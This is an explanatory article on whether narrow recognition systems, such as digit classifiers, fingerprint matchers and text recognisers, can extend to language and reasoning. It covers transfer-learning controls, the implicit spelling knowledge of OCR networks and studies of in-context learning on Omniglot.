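# Can narrow recognition systems extend to language and reasoning?

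## What a recognition system is, and the ways it could be used beyond its task

A recogniser is a system trained to sort inputs such as images or sounds into known categories, match them with each other, or transcribe them. Character recognisers turn pictures of letters and digits into text, and banks have used them for decades to read cheques. Fingerprint matchers compare two prints and estimate whether the same finger made both. Each does one job quickly and well, so people often ask whether similar software could handle language, and then reasoning.

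Researchers disagree about whether small successes of this sort lead towards general intelligence, but much of the question is mechanical and depends on which parts of a recogniser could serve a new task and what developers would have to add.

### Inside a digit classifier

The standard small example is a classifier of handwritten digits. Most such classifiers train on MNIST, a public collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so the input x is a list of 784 brightness values.

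The computation has two steps. The earlier layers of the network turn x into another list of numbers, φ(x), known as the features. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a typical network with layers 256 units wide, which makes φ(x) a list of 256 numbers. The last part, the output layer, multiplies φ(x) by a table of weights W that has one row per digit. This gives ten scores, z = Wφ(x), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

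$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_0} + e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_9}}$$

Suppose the score for "3" is 6, the score for "8" is 3, and the other eight scores are 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 403 for "3", 20 for "8" and 1 for each of the other digits, which add up to about 431. The classifier therefore gives "3" a probability of 93.5%, "8" about 4.7%, and each of the other digits about 0.2%. Training adjusts W and the weights inside φ until the right digit gets a high probability on the labelled examples. The training objective is this probability of the right digit, together with the images and labels that define the task.

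Such a system cannot produce a sentence. For any image and any weights, it outputs ten positive numbers, one for each digit, that add up to one. More training images or a larger φ would not change this, even if the features came to represent all of English grammar.

The same limit applies to letters. *EMNIST* (2017) put handwritten letters into the same 28 by 28 format as the digits, so a digit classifier can process a picture of an "A", but W has no row for it. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested non-digit images on a classifier that got 1.69% of the test digits wrong. The average probability of its top digit was 92% on printed letters, 86% on handwritten characters from a separate collection, and 91% on random noise. These probabilities tended to be lower than those for correctly read digits. In random pairings of a correctly read digit with a printed letter, the digit scored higher about 85 times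 in 100, where chance would give 50. A developer could use that difference to flag an image as probably not a digit, but not to identify the letter.

A deployed recogniser also normally no longer learns, because training is a separate phase that has ended. In *Transfer Learning for Latin and Chinese Characters with Deep Neural Networks* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012), training stopped when the validation error reached zero, when the size of the adjustments hit a set minimum, or after 50 passes without improvement. After that, reading another million cheques does not change the weights. Some text recognisers are a partial exception, because they read a page twice and use the letters they recognised with high confidence the first time as patterns for the unclear ones. This helps with unusual typefaces, but the task is still the same.

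The earlier layers compute features φ(x) for any image, and only W ties them to the ten answers, so Cireşan and colleagues describe everything below the last layer as a general-purpose feature extractor. If digit training produced anything of wider use, it would be in φ. It may not have, because the objective rewards only what helps to tell ten digits apart, and training can discard the rest.

### Inside a fingerprint matcher

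A fingerprint matcher returns a score for a pair of prints. *pft 2003*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes tests in which each call to a vendor's matcher took two prints and returned one number.

*Synthetic Fingerprints for Children Under Four* (2026) shows how a recognition system turns a similarity score into a decision. One program locates the minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. A second program, bozorth3, compares the minutiae from two prints and returns a similarity score. To set a threshold, the researchers scored 18,127 pairs of prints from different fingers and chose 26, the smallest whole number at or above the 99.9th percentile of those scores. At that threshold, 0.14% of the different-finger pairs still counted as matches. Because the dataset was small, the researchers also reported results at the stricter conventional threshold of 40.

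Bozorth3 is a hand-written procedure, so it has no learned features to carry anywhere. Newer matchers do have them. DeepPrint, the network in *Learning a Fixed-Length Fingerprint Representation* (2019), turns each print into a vector R of fixed length and compares two prints by

$$s(R_p, R_g) = R_p^{\mathsf T} R_g$$

which is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and equals 1 when they point the same way. Here R plays the part that φ(x) plays for digits. Adding DeepPrint's score to that of a minutiae matcher improved accuracy, so the vector evidently holds something about a print that the list of minutiae leaves out. The system's answer is still one number about two fingers.

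### New examples, new tasks, and the words "narrow" and "general"

A recogniser can do very well on new images and still have no ability outside its task. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, distinguishes degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a known task after training on many similar ones, as when a classifier sorts unseen photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation means handling a whole category of tasks without further human help, including situations the system's makers could not have foreseen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

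Test scores for recognisers nearly always measure the local kind, and even that can be fragile. In the early 1990s, systems trained on digits written by census employees made errors on fewer than 1% of those employees' digits but about 10% of digits written by high-school students, although only the writers had changed. *Cold Case*, a 2019 paper, addressed a related worry that researchers had tuned their methods to the same 10,000 MNIST test images for a quarter of a century. It reconstructed 50,000 more test digits that had gone missing and ran well-known algorithms on them. Both checks tested only digit reading, so they don't show whether a digit reader could do anything else.

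Chollet argues that a machine's high skill at one task is weak evidence of broader ability. A person who plays chess well must have used a general capacity to learn, because nobody is born knowing chess. A program can play well without that capacity, because its developers can give it almost any level of skill through built-in knowledge or enough training data.

The two ends of this range are usually called narrow and general. A definition on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes narrow AI as able to operate only in a fairly limited domain, such as chess or driving, while a general system could learn a broad range of tasks. It adds that there are degrees in between. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) puts these degrees on a scale from G.0, no ability in any domain, to G.5, the full range of human cognitive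 tasks. It places the Go program AlphaGo at G.1, Waymo's self-driving car at G.2 and the 2022 chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3. A digit classifier belongs at G.1, the level for systems that master one task but can't transfer that ability even to closely related tasks.

Counting tasks is a flawed way to measure how general a system is. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out that a language model "only does language", yet language covers so much that calling it one domain is nearly meaningless. The paper proposes asking instead whether the system or its human engineers do the adapting. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) similarly calls a system narrow if it usually needs human reprogramming after a small change in its context or specification. Counting tasks and asking who does the adapting can give different results. When engineers refit a digit network to read letters, it covers more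 tasks but depends on engineers just as much. Even the highest level of generality does not mean unlimited ability, since Chollet calls even human intelligence general only in a limited sense.

### Six routes to a new task

Engineers have several ways to get a trained recogniser, or a system built like one, to do a new job. They differ in which parts of the system they change.

- A new output layer on frozen features. Frozen means that the weights of φ stay as the old training left them. Engineers discard W and train a new table W′ with one row per new category, so that a letter reader computes softmax(W′φ(x)) with 26 rows instead of ten. Researchers also call this a linear probe, because it tests what a plain weighted sum can get out of the features.
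- Fine-tuning. The start is the same, but the new training also adjusts φ, beginning from its old values.
- Reprogramming. Both φ and W stay frozen. What engineers learn is an encoding h that turns the new input into an image, and a rule g that reinterprets the old answers, giving g(softmax(Wφ(h(t)))) for a new input t. A digit classifier might receive a customer's message as a pattern of grey squares, with "0" standing for a complaint and "1" for praise. Researchers have made image classifiers count squares in this way.
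- Zero-shot prompting. Nobody trains anything, and the user puts the new task into the input. This needs a model whose input has room for a description of a task, which 784 brightness values do not offer in any form that a digit classifier has learned to use.
- Attachment to another model. The recogniser's features become input to a second network, typically a language model, which is a network trained to predict the next piece of text. An image network joined to a language model in this way makes a vision-language model. Training may touch little more than the connection between the two.
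- Training afresh on broader data. Engineers keep the design, or only the general idea, and start again from random weights with a wider objective.

CLIP, the image model in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), shows how these routes can be combined in one system. Its developers trained it from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs to match each picture with its own text. A user can then type the names of new categories and take the best match for a picture, with no further training. The developers tested this zero-shot use on more than 30 datasets. In linear-probe tests, CLIP's frozen features also did better than the best publicly available model trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The flexibility came from changing the training objective at the start, since a network trained only on a fixed list of photograph labels has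 no input for typed names.

How much the old recogniser contributes to a new ability depends on how it is extended. If the network is trained afresh, only its design carries over. If it is attached to a language model, that model may supply all of the language. In reprogramming, the learned encoding may do much of the processing before the frozen network receives any input. The developer's knowledge matters too. Chollet distinguishes tasks that are new to a system from tasks that are new to both the system and its developer. A developer who collects 26 sets of labelled letters already knows the task, so it is new only to the network.

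### Three controls

When an ability appears after one of these changes, it could come from the old training, the new training, or the network's design, or the task could simply be easy. Researchers tell these explanations apart with controls, which are comparison runs that lack one of the suspected causes. Cireşan and colleagues, who ran an unusually full set of controls, trained an eight-layer network on 344,307 handwritten digits, replaced its ten outputs with 26, trained it again on 69,522 uppercase letters, and tested it on 11,941 other letters.

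| Starting point | Layers trained on letters | Errors on new letters |
|---|---|---|
| Digit network | new output layer only | 4.13% |
| Untrained network, random weights | new output layer only | 38.44% |
| Raw pixels, no feature layers | output layer only | 42.96% |
| Raw pixels, one intermediate layer of 200 units | both layers | 4.03% |
| Digit network | all (fine-tuning) | 2.09% |
| Untrained network, random weights | all (from scratch) | 2.07% |

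The first control is an untrained network of the same design. Even random weights produce features that a new output layer can use, so good results from frozen features are hard to interpret without the same test on random ones. The error was 38.44% with random weights and 4.13% with weights trained on digits, and the difference is due to the digit training. The gap shrinks as more of the network is retrained on letters. With the top two layers retrained, the errors were 11.74% from random weights and 2.36% from digit weights. With only the first two convolutional layers frozen (the layers that slide small filters across the image), they were 2.7% and 2.23%.

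The second control is a simple baseline. A weighted sum of raw pixels misclassifies 42.96% of letters. But a small network with one intermediate layer, trained only on letters, reached an error rate of 4.03%, slightly better than the frozen digit features with a new output layer. The comparison is uneven, because the small network had roughly 173,000 weights trained on letters and the new output layer had only 5,200. Still, it shows that a 4% error rate is not hard to reach on this task.

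For text, the usual baseline is word counts. For a different purpose, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a one-layer network on the words in Reuters news stories, ignoring their order, and it sorted the stories into six subjects with a 2.53% error rate. An image classifier reprogrammed to sort news by subject could therefore score well without understanding sentences. An even simpler baseline is to always guess the most common category, which gives high accuracy when one category dominates.

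The third control is a model trained from scratch on the new task. How it compares with a pretrained network depends heavily on how much data the new task has. With all the letters available, pretraining on digits did not improve accuracy (2.09% errors against 2.07%), though the pretrained network learned faster. With ten examples of each letter, the pretrained network made 8.98% errors and the network trained from scratch made 17.85%.

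Cireşan and colleagues also tested transfer between scripts, using a larger network. Features trained on 1,000 Chinese characters and frozen under a new output layer gave a 3.35% error rate on Latin capitals, compared with 1.89% for a network trained from scratch. In the other direction, features trained on Latin capitals gave a 31.10% error rate on the 1,000 Chinese characters, compared with 4.84% from scratch. This was still much better than an untrained network with a new output layer, which got 96.86% of the Chinese characters wrong.

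## Character recognisers and the language they pick up

The digit and letter classifiers described so far take one character at a time, so their training data don't show which letters tend to follow which. Text recognisers usually take a whole word or line. Their training images show real words, often in real sentences, so the network could also learn some spelling, or even some grammar. Researchers call this an implicit language model. Xie, Sun and colleagues used the term in *Learning Spatial-Semantic Context with Fully Convolutional Recurrent Network* (2016) for a system that learns regularities of a language without directly learning which word is likely to come next.

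### A line reader tested on shuffled sentences

Sabir, Rawls and Natarajan (2018), in *Implicit Language Model in LSTM for OCR*, measured how much language a character-recognition LSTM picks up. An LSTM is a kind of recurrent network, which processes its input in steps and carries information from one step to the next. Their network reads a line of text in slices two pixels wide and 30 pixels high, one per step. The recurrent layers scan the slices in both directions, so the score for any slice can depend on the letters to its left and right.

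At every slice the network gives a probability to each character and to a "blank". A fixed rule then merges repeated characters and drops the blanks, so that "_tt_r_ee_e" becomes "tree". Many slice-by-slice sequences π lead to the same text l, and training raises their total probability given the image x:

$$p(l \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to l} \; \prod_{t} p(\pi_t \mid x)$$

Researchers call this objective CTC, for connectionist temporal classification. It has no term for how likely l is as English, so any knowledge of English has to enter through the separate probabilities p(π_t | x), each of which the network computes from the whole line.

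The researchers trained the network on 32,180 sentences from *A Tale of Two Cities* and *Ivanhoe*, printed in six fonts. It made almost no errors in those fonts, so they tested it in three others, on 3,742 sentences from *Wuthering Heights*. Then they shuffled the characters within each sentence and printed the sentences again. Both versions have the same characters in the same font, so a network that used only shapes should do about equally well on them.

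The network did worse on the shuffled text in all three fonts. The character error rate counts wrong, missing and extra characters as a share of the true text. It rose from 0.5% on normal sentences to 2.9% on shuffled ones in Arial Narrow, from 7.2% to 8.6% in Times, and only from 2.4% to 2.6% in Comic Bold. So the network had learned something about English, but most of its accuracy came from the shapes of the characters. Sabir and colleagues also point to a 2013 experiment by Ul-Hasan and Breuel, who trained similar networks on one language and tested them on others that use the same letters. The error rates differed by up to 3.6 percentage points, which Sabir and colleagues attribute to the networks learning about the language they were trained on.

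### How far the context reaches

To find out how many neighbouring letters the network uses, Sabir and colleagues tested it on isolated sequences of two to seven lowercase letters. They left out spaces because runs of consecutive spaces might cause errors and exaggerate the effect. Some sequences appeared more than ten times in the training sentences, and others never appeared.

A sequence that never appeared in the training text can still contain familiar parts. "Ameoy" does not appear in the two novels, but "ame", "eo" and "oy" do. In Arial Narrow, the error on ordinary unseen sequences fell from 4.9% at two letters to 1.5% at seven, presumably because longer sequences contain more of these fragments. To control for this, the researchers built a stricter "purely unseen" set of sequences, such as "bcgpq", in which no shorter part appears in the training text either. If longer sequences were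 easier to read for some reason unrelated to spelling, the error would fall on these too.

| Letters in the sequence | Arial Narrow, common | Arial Narrow, purely unseen | Comic Bold, common | Comic Bold, purely unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9% | 4.9% | 2.4% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 7.9% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 5.0% | 2.2% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 0.4% | – | 2.1% | – |
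| 7 | 0.4% | – | 2.0% | – |

The error on purely unseen sequences did not fall with length in either font. In Comic Bold it rose, perhaps because unfamiliar neighbours led the network to misread letters. On common sequences the error stopped improving at five letters, and the researchers concluded that the network uses up to five characters of context. That figure is rough, because in Arial Narrow most of the gain came between two and three letters and the later steps are a tenth of a point.

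### Why training stops at spelling

Suppose a line contains the word "will" and its third letter is blurred, so that it could be a small l or a capital I. Two kinds of evidence bear on the letter, and the ideal way to combine them is to multiply:

$$P(\text{letter} \mid \text{image, neighbours}) \;\propto\; P(\text{image} \mid \text{letter}) \times P(\text{letter} \mid \text{neighbours})$$

Suppose the shape slightly favours I over l, by 0.55 to 0.45, but l is 99 times as common as I between "wi" and "l" in the training text. Multiplying the two gives 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.446 for l and 0.55 × 0.01 ≈ 0.006 for I, so l has a probability of about 98.8%. The training penalty for a letter is roughly minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Here it would be 0.80 using the shape alone and 0.01 using the neighbouring letters as well, so training pushes the network towards using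 the neighbours.

If the print is sharp and the shape alone gives l a probability of 99.99%, the penalty is already 0.0001, and knowledge of spelling can reduce it by at most that much. Training therefore teaches spelling only to the extent that shapes leave doubt. A real network holds letter shapes and spelling in the same weights, so it does not do this multiplication as a separate step.

The results for single letters mostly fit this account. In Times, the network of Sabir and colleagues often took l for I. On common sequences it misread l 20.6% of the time with two letters to go on, 4.3% with three and 0.5% with five. It also took e for c in Times, but context did not help, and the error stayed between 70% and 73% at every length. The researchers looked for a reason and found none. Perhaps, though they did not test this, a Times e looked so much like the c of the training fonts that the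 shape evidence strongly favoured c and outweighed the spelling.

Knowledge of grammar or subject matter would reduce the penalty only where spelling also leaves doubt, for instance when the first letter of "hat" could be a b. Clear print rarely leaves that much doubt. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) tested the two kinds of knowledge separately. It gave Kraken and Tesseract, two recognisers that also use recurrent layers, printed Ancient Greek and Arabic text with either the words or the characters out of order. Scrambling the characters raised the median error by 2.5 to 6 points, although one of the four increases was not statistically significant. Scrambling the words changed it by −0.4 to +0.05 points. These recognisers made some use of the order of letters and almost none of the order of words.

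Some researchers argue that a hard enough prediction task would force a network to learn far more than spelling, but transcribing clear print isn't hard in that way.

### Training on words and training on random strings

Sabir and colleagues changed the test text and kept the training the same. Other researchers have changed the training text, which is a more direct control because it shows how a recogniser performs when it has had no language to learn.

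Xie and colleagues did this for handwritten Chinese, recorded as pen movements. They shuffled the order of the characters in every training line, partly because their training and test collections used the same texts and a network could have memorised the wording. On a separate competition dataset, this recogniser got 93.53% of characters right. Accuracy rose to 95.19% when they trained a second network on the first one's output, with sentences in their proper order, and to 97.15% when they added a table of three-character statistics drawn from about 56 million characters of text. The language data removed more than half of the first recogniser's errors, but the engineers had deliberately added it from outside, as ordinary text.

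Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *On Vocabulary Reliance in Scene Text Recognition* that recognisers for photographed signs and labels do much better on words from their training set than on other words. They called this vocabulary reliance. They trained four well-known designs on the same images, and all four read 91% to 93% of the words from the training set correctly, compared with 69% to 76% of the others.

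The familiar words might have been easier to read because they appeared in clearer photographs. To check, Wan and colleagues made two training sets of about seven million images each, one showing words from a fixed list and the other showing random strings. They trained a reader on each set, using an attention-based decoder, which produces letters one at a time and takes each letter into account when choosing the next. The reader trained on words correctly read 93.7% of test images whose words were on the list and 61.0% of the rest. The reader trained on random strings read 83.2% and 73.3%. Training on the word list therefore raised accuracy by about 10 points on listed words and lowered it by about 12 on all others. The reader trained on random strings had no vocabulary and still did 10 points better on the listed words, so about 10 points of the other reader's 33-point gap come from the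 images and the remaining 23 or so from vocabulary.

The reader's design also matters. One that finds and classifies each character separately, again trained on the word list, read 78.8% of the unlisted words. Training the attention-based reader on an equal mix of the two training sets also helped, and it then read 93.0% of the listed words and 80.1% of the unlisted ones. The *Out-of-Vocabulary Challenge Report* (2022) describes a competition on reading words outside the training vocabulary.

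More recent handwriting readers have the same weakness. In *N-gram Injection into Transformers for Dynamic Language Model Adaptation*, Meyer, Guichard and colleagues (2026) split a standard collection of English handwriting into two groups of words with different letter patterns. They trained readers on one group and tested them on both. TrOCR, a widely used reader, had a character error rate of 6.7% on new images from the first group and 21.4% on the second. The handwriting came from the same collection, so the two groups differ mostly in spelling.

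Removing a recogniser's knowledge of spelling doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Meyer and colleagues also tested a design that suppresses this kind of learning, which was built for number plates, where the order of characters follows no rules. On handwriting, its error rate was 15.5% on the familiar letter patterns and 29.8% on the unfamiliar ones, worse than TrOCR on both. Making the spelling knowledge replaceable worked better. The researchers gave a small recogniser a table of five-letter statistics as an extra input, and at test time swapped in a table made from words like those in the unfamiliar group. The error rate on that group fell from 18.0% to 10.1% without any new images. With three-letter statistics, it stayed at 18.1%.

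### When a likelier word replaces the printed one

Spelling knowledge that corrects blurred letters will sometimes also wrongly change clear ones. Suppose a sign really is printed "wiIl", with a capital I, and the shape evidence favours I by 95 to 5. Multiplying by the same 99-to-1 preference for l from the neighbours gives l a probability of 84%, so the reader outputs "will".

*Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?* (Zhang, 2026) examines nine current specialised readers of English text in photographs. They scored between 89% and 97% on the six standard tests, and many people regard the problem as nearly solved. Zhang sorted the test images by the rarity of the word and of its rarest three-letter sequence. Accuracy was 10 to 18 percentage points lower on images in the rarest fifth on both counts than on images in the middle. The typical mistake was to replace the printed word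 with a familiar one. PARSeq, one of the stronger readers, read "VEICHLES" as "VEHICLES" and "Reking" as "Relishing". Its average confidence in its wrong answers was 0.93 in the rare group and 0.89 in the middle group, so a developer could not catch these errors by looking for low confidence.

A larger image network did not help. Zhang compared versions of one reader with 158 million and 1 billion weights, which scored 86.9% and 86.5% on the rare group. Zhang blames decoders that produce letters one at a time, and the only change that clearly helped was switching to a modern reader trained with CTC, which scored 2.5 points higher than PARSeq. That explanation is probably incomplete, because CRNN, an older and much smaller CTC reader, had the widest gap of the nine, and the modern one still made the "VEHICLES" mistake. Zhang suggests changing the training objective, since both kinds of training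 reward matching the whole word.

On clean printed pages the older recognisers rarely do this. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) scrambled the inner letters of some words on each page and gave the pages to 15 systems. When Tesseract and docTR, another conventional recogniser, misread a scrambled English word, they never produced the original word. Readers built with a language model often did. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-OCR transcribing "ayreadl" as "already". Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to conventional recognisers having essentially no language knowledge. The shuffling experiments suggest that this is a little too strong, at least for Tesseract. A better explanation may be that these pages were sharp enough for nearly every letter to be identified from its shape, since Tesseract misread under 1% of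 the scrambled words.

### What the readers cannot do with the text

Given a photograph of the question "What is the capital of France?", any of these recognisers can at best return the question as text. A line reader, unlike a digit classifier, can spell "Paris", but every image in its training was paired with its transcription, so nothing in training connected a question with a reply. It also has no input for instructions, because it receives only the picture.

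A line reader also cannot continue a text beyond what the picture shows. The network of Sabir and colleagues outputs at most one character at each of its 700 steps, and it should output none for blank paper. Karamolegkou and colleagues note that the task limits both the length and the alphabet of a conventional recogniser's output. Line readers with a letter-by-letter decoder come closest to a language model, since they choose each letter partly from the ones before it. But they learn only the spelling of their training words that way, which *Coverage Governs Accuracy* (2026), a paper on recognising Manchu, describes as of limited help when most of the test words are new. Engineers have to pass a transcribed sentence to another system to translate it, summarise it or check whether it is true.

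## Handwritten characters and learning a new class from a few examples

A digit classifier can't read letters until engineers retrain it on labelled ones, whereas a person who sees an unfamiliar letter once can usually recognize it on another page. Researchers have given networks something like this skill by training them only on handwritten characters and number labels, and their experiments show fairly clearly which features of the training data produce it.

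### Omniglot, a test of learning from one example

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) presented Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems, with 20 drawings of each character. MNIST, by contrast, has few classes and thousands of examples of each. The researchers wanted to test two things that people did much better than machines. People can learn a concept from one example, where standard algorithms needed tens or hundreds, and can use it for more than recognition, such as drawing new examples. Characters suited these tests because people learn them naturally and researchers already used them to compare algorithms.

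In the best-known Omniglot task, a person or program sees one drawing of a new character and must pick the matching one from 20 characters in the same alphabet. Guessing gives a 95% error rate. The error rate was 38.8% for a simple comparison of shapes, 13.5% for a standard image network, 8.0% for a network built for the task, and 4.5% for people. A program by Omniglot's creators had an error rate of 3.3%. It describes each character as a series of pen strokes. It had been trained on images and recorded pen movements from 30 other alphabets to learn how strokes usually run, so it began the task with a lot of knowledge about handwriting.

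Networks caught up later, partly because researchers made the test easier. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, retrained a leading network that had a 4.0% error rate on a popular variant, where the 20 characters come from different alphabets and training includes rotated copies. Its error rate was 13.7% on the original task and about 30% when it was trained on only five alphabets, while the stroke program's stayed near 4%. By 2024 deep networks were close to optimal on one-example classification, according to *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024).

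Many of these networks acquired the skill through meta-learning, which means training on thousands of small classification problems with different classes each time. Learning from examples was their training objective, so their success is less surprising than it would be if nothing in the objective had required the skill.

### A network that could have memorised everything

Large language models can learn a new task from a few examples in their input, although their developers did not set out to train that ability. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns from its input, or context, while its weights stay fixed. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, used Omniglot to find out what causes it. They trained a transformer, the network design behind large language models, with 12 layers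 and about 830,000 weights. In a transformer like this, each position in the input can draw directly on every earlier position.

Each input had eight pictures of characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth picture that the network had to label. Unlike in meta-learning, every character kept the same number as its label throughout training. The network could therefore succeed by storing the labels in its weights, as an ordinary classifier does. The researchers call this in-weights learning. The network could also look for the same character among the eight examples and copy its label.

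Both strategies give the same answer in training, so the researchers needed tests where the answers differ. The table shortens the eight examples to two and assumes that in training X was always labeled 24, Y 25 and Z 26.

| Sequence | Examples shown | Picture to label | Answer from the examples | Answer from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X = 24, Y = 25 | X | 24 | 24 |
| In-context test | P = 0, Q = 1 | P | 0 | none |
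| In-weights test | Y = 25, Z = 26 | X | none | 24 |

In the in-context test, P and Q are characters that never appeared in training. The actual test showed four drawings of each and assigned 0 and 1 to them at random in every sequence, so the network could not have learned the labels in training. The researchers compared only the network's scores for 0 and 1, which makes chance 50%. In the in-weights test, the examples don't include the character to be labelled, and a random guess is right about once in 1,600 times.

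### Which data produce the skill

Chan and colleagues then varied the training data but kept the network the same. They reported accuracy in plots, so the size of each effect is harder to state than its direction.

The most important factor was burstiness, the tendency of an item to occur several times close together. In a bursty sequence, the character to be labelled appeared three times among the eight examples. A second character also appeared three times, so that the network could not succeed by picking the most common label. In the other sequences, all the pictures were random. With 1,600 characters, eight random examples include the one to be labelled only about 0.5% of the time, so the network almost never had a label to copy. The larger the share of bursty sequences, the better the network did on the in-context test and the worse it did on the in-weights test.

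The network needed many characters as well as bursty sequences to learn in context. With 90% of sequences bursty, in-context learning improved as the researchers went from 100 characters to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which they reached by rotating and flipping the originals. In-weights learning got worse, partly because each character came up less often, but the network still memorised 1,600 characters more slowly when the researchers allowed for this.

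Two other changes strengthened in-context learning by making labels harder to memorise. In one, each character had several possible labels, and the label stayed the same only within a sequence. In the other, the researchers varied the pictures of each character more, from one repeated image to all 20 drawings. They were surprised that this helped, because it also makes matching harder, but it hurt memorisation more than it hurt matching. The network learned to use the examples where its stored labels were unreliable, much as text recognisers learn spelling only where letter shapes are ambiguous.

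Uneven frequencies had a different effect. The researchers made some characters much more common than others, following Zipf's law, under which the character of rank x appears with probability

$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

At α = 0 all characters are equally common, and the network learned only in context. At α = 3 the three most common characters make up 97% of the data, and in-context learning disappeared. At α = 1, roughly the value for words in natural languages, the network did well on the in-context test and also remembered the labels of the ten most common characters, which by the formula account for about 29% of the data. It never memorised the rare ones. So uneven frequencies didn't strengthen in-context learning, but moderately uneven frequencies let the network learn in context and also memorise the common characters.

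The network's design also mattered. The researchers trained recurrent networks, including LSTMs like those in many text recognisers, on the same kind of data, and none of the 60 runs did better than chance on the in-context test. Other researchers have since found conditions under which recurrent networks can learn in context, but transformers do so more reliably.

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, found that a two-layer transformer trained on a similar task uses a simple procedure. The first layer copies information about each example onto the position of its label. The second layer compares the item to be labelled with all these positions and copies the label from the one that matches. Researchers call the part that does the matching and copying an induction head. The procedure works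 for characters the network has never seen, because it depends only on whether two pictures look alike.

### The skill can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of training for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences. Accuracy on the in-context test rose and then declined while the training loss kept falling, so a developer could not have detected the decline from the loss alone.

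Adding layers did not prevent the decline. More characters, or Zipf frequencies with α = 1, delayed it. A penalty on large weights seemed to stop it for as long as the researchers trained, but with the penalty the network memorised few or no labels. Wider networks lost less, which suggests that the two strategies compete for space inside the network.

Why would training abandon a strategy that works? A different group, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, proposed a simple model in which the prediction for an input x is a mixture of two predictors:

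$$f(x) = \alpha(x)\,g(x) + (1-\alpha(x))\,h(x)$$

Here g uses only the item to be labelled and remembers its past labels, and h uses only the labels in the context. The weight α(x), which has nothing to do with Zipf's exponent, moves towards whichever predictor has the lower error on that input. The memoriser g starts badly and improves. With C possible labels and n past examples of the item, the main term in its extra penalty is

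$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln n}{n}$$

For ten labels, that is about 1.04 after 10 examples, 0.21 after 100 and 0.03 after 1,000. The copier h can work from the start, but it averages over the labels in the context and cannot completely ignore the wrong ones. With eight examples in the context, five of them from other classes, and the settings the researchers used for their plot, its penalty can't fall below about 0.19. Copying is therefore better for items the model has rarely seen and memory is better for items it has seen often, which with enough training includes every item.

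The researchers tested this on Omniglot with 20 common characters, which made up 90% of the data, and 1,603 rare ones. The transformer at first used the context for the rare characters, but lost that ability as the training set grew from 10,000 samples to a million. They also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a small language model from Google, on eight questions about where named people live. Before fine-tuning, the model always answered "Kjheergg" when the prompt said that somebody lived in the made-up city of that name. Afterwards it sometimes gave the city it had memorised. Eight questions are a tiny sample, but the direction of the change fits the theory.

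The theory does not fully explain the result of Singh and colleagues, because the context in their data always contained the right label, so in principle copying could have done as well as memory. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) changed the data so that one of the examples was the drawing to be labelled itself, instead of another person's drawing of the same character. In-context learning then persisted. It probably faded in the earlier runs because two people's drawings never match exactly, and recalling a label from memory does not depend on that match.

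They also found that the strategy that replaces in-context learning relies on both memory and context. Their two-layer network, given two examples per sequence, ended up using remembered labels to choose among the labels in the context. When the right label was in the context but paired with the wrong picture, the network still chose it 98.7% of the time, against 50% by chance. When the right label was missing, it did barely better than chance.

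### Follow-ups on the trade-off

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the Omniglot experiment with 40 million training steps and four runs of each design, and saw the same rise and decline. They also trained networks on sequences in which the labels changed every time, so the networks could not memorise them. All four designs came close to 100% within a million steps. This is the clearest control for the effect of fixed labels, although these runs were much shorter than those in which the skill faded.

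Researchers disagree about whether one network can hold both kinds of learning on Zipf-distributed data. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield gave transformers and 530 people a task with the same structure. People who trained on equally common images got 85.7% right on new images and 7.3% on images they could answer only from memory. With very uneven frequencies (α = 4), the figures were 17.0% and 97.4%. The transformers showed the same reversal. At α = 1, some networks learned one strategy and some the other, and none learned both well, so an average over several networks could hide the split. Chan, Santoro and colleagues did report single models with both abilities, but they used different networks, so the result may depend on the set-up. In Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's task, mixing the two kinds of data worked better. When half the items came from an even distribution and half from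 a skewed one (α = 2), 62% of the transformers and 34% of the people learned both.

### How far the skill reaches

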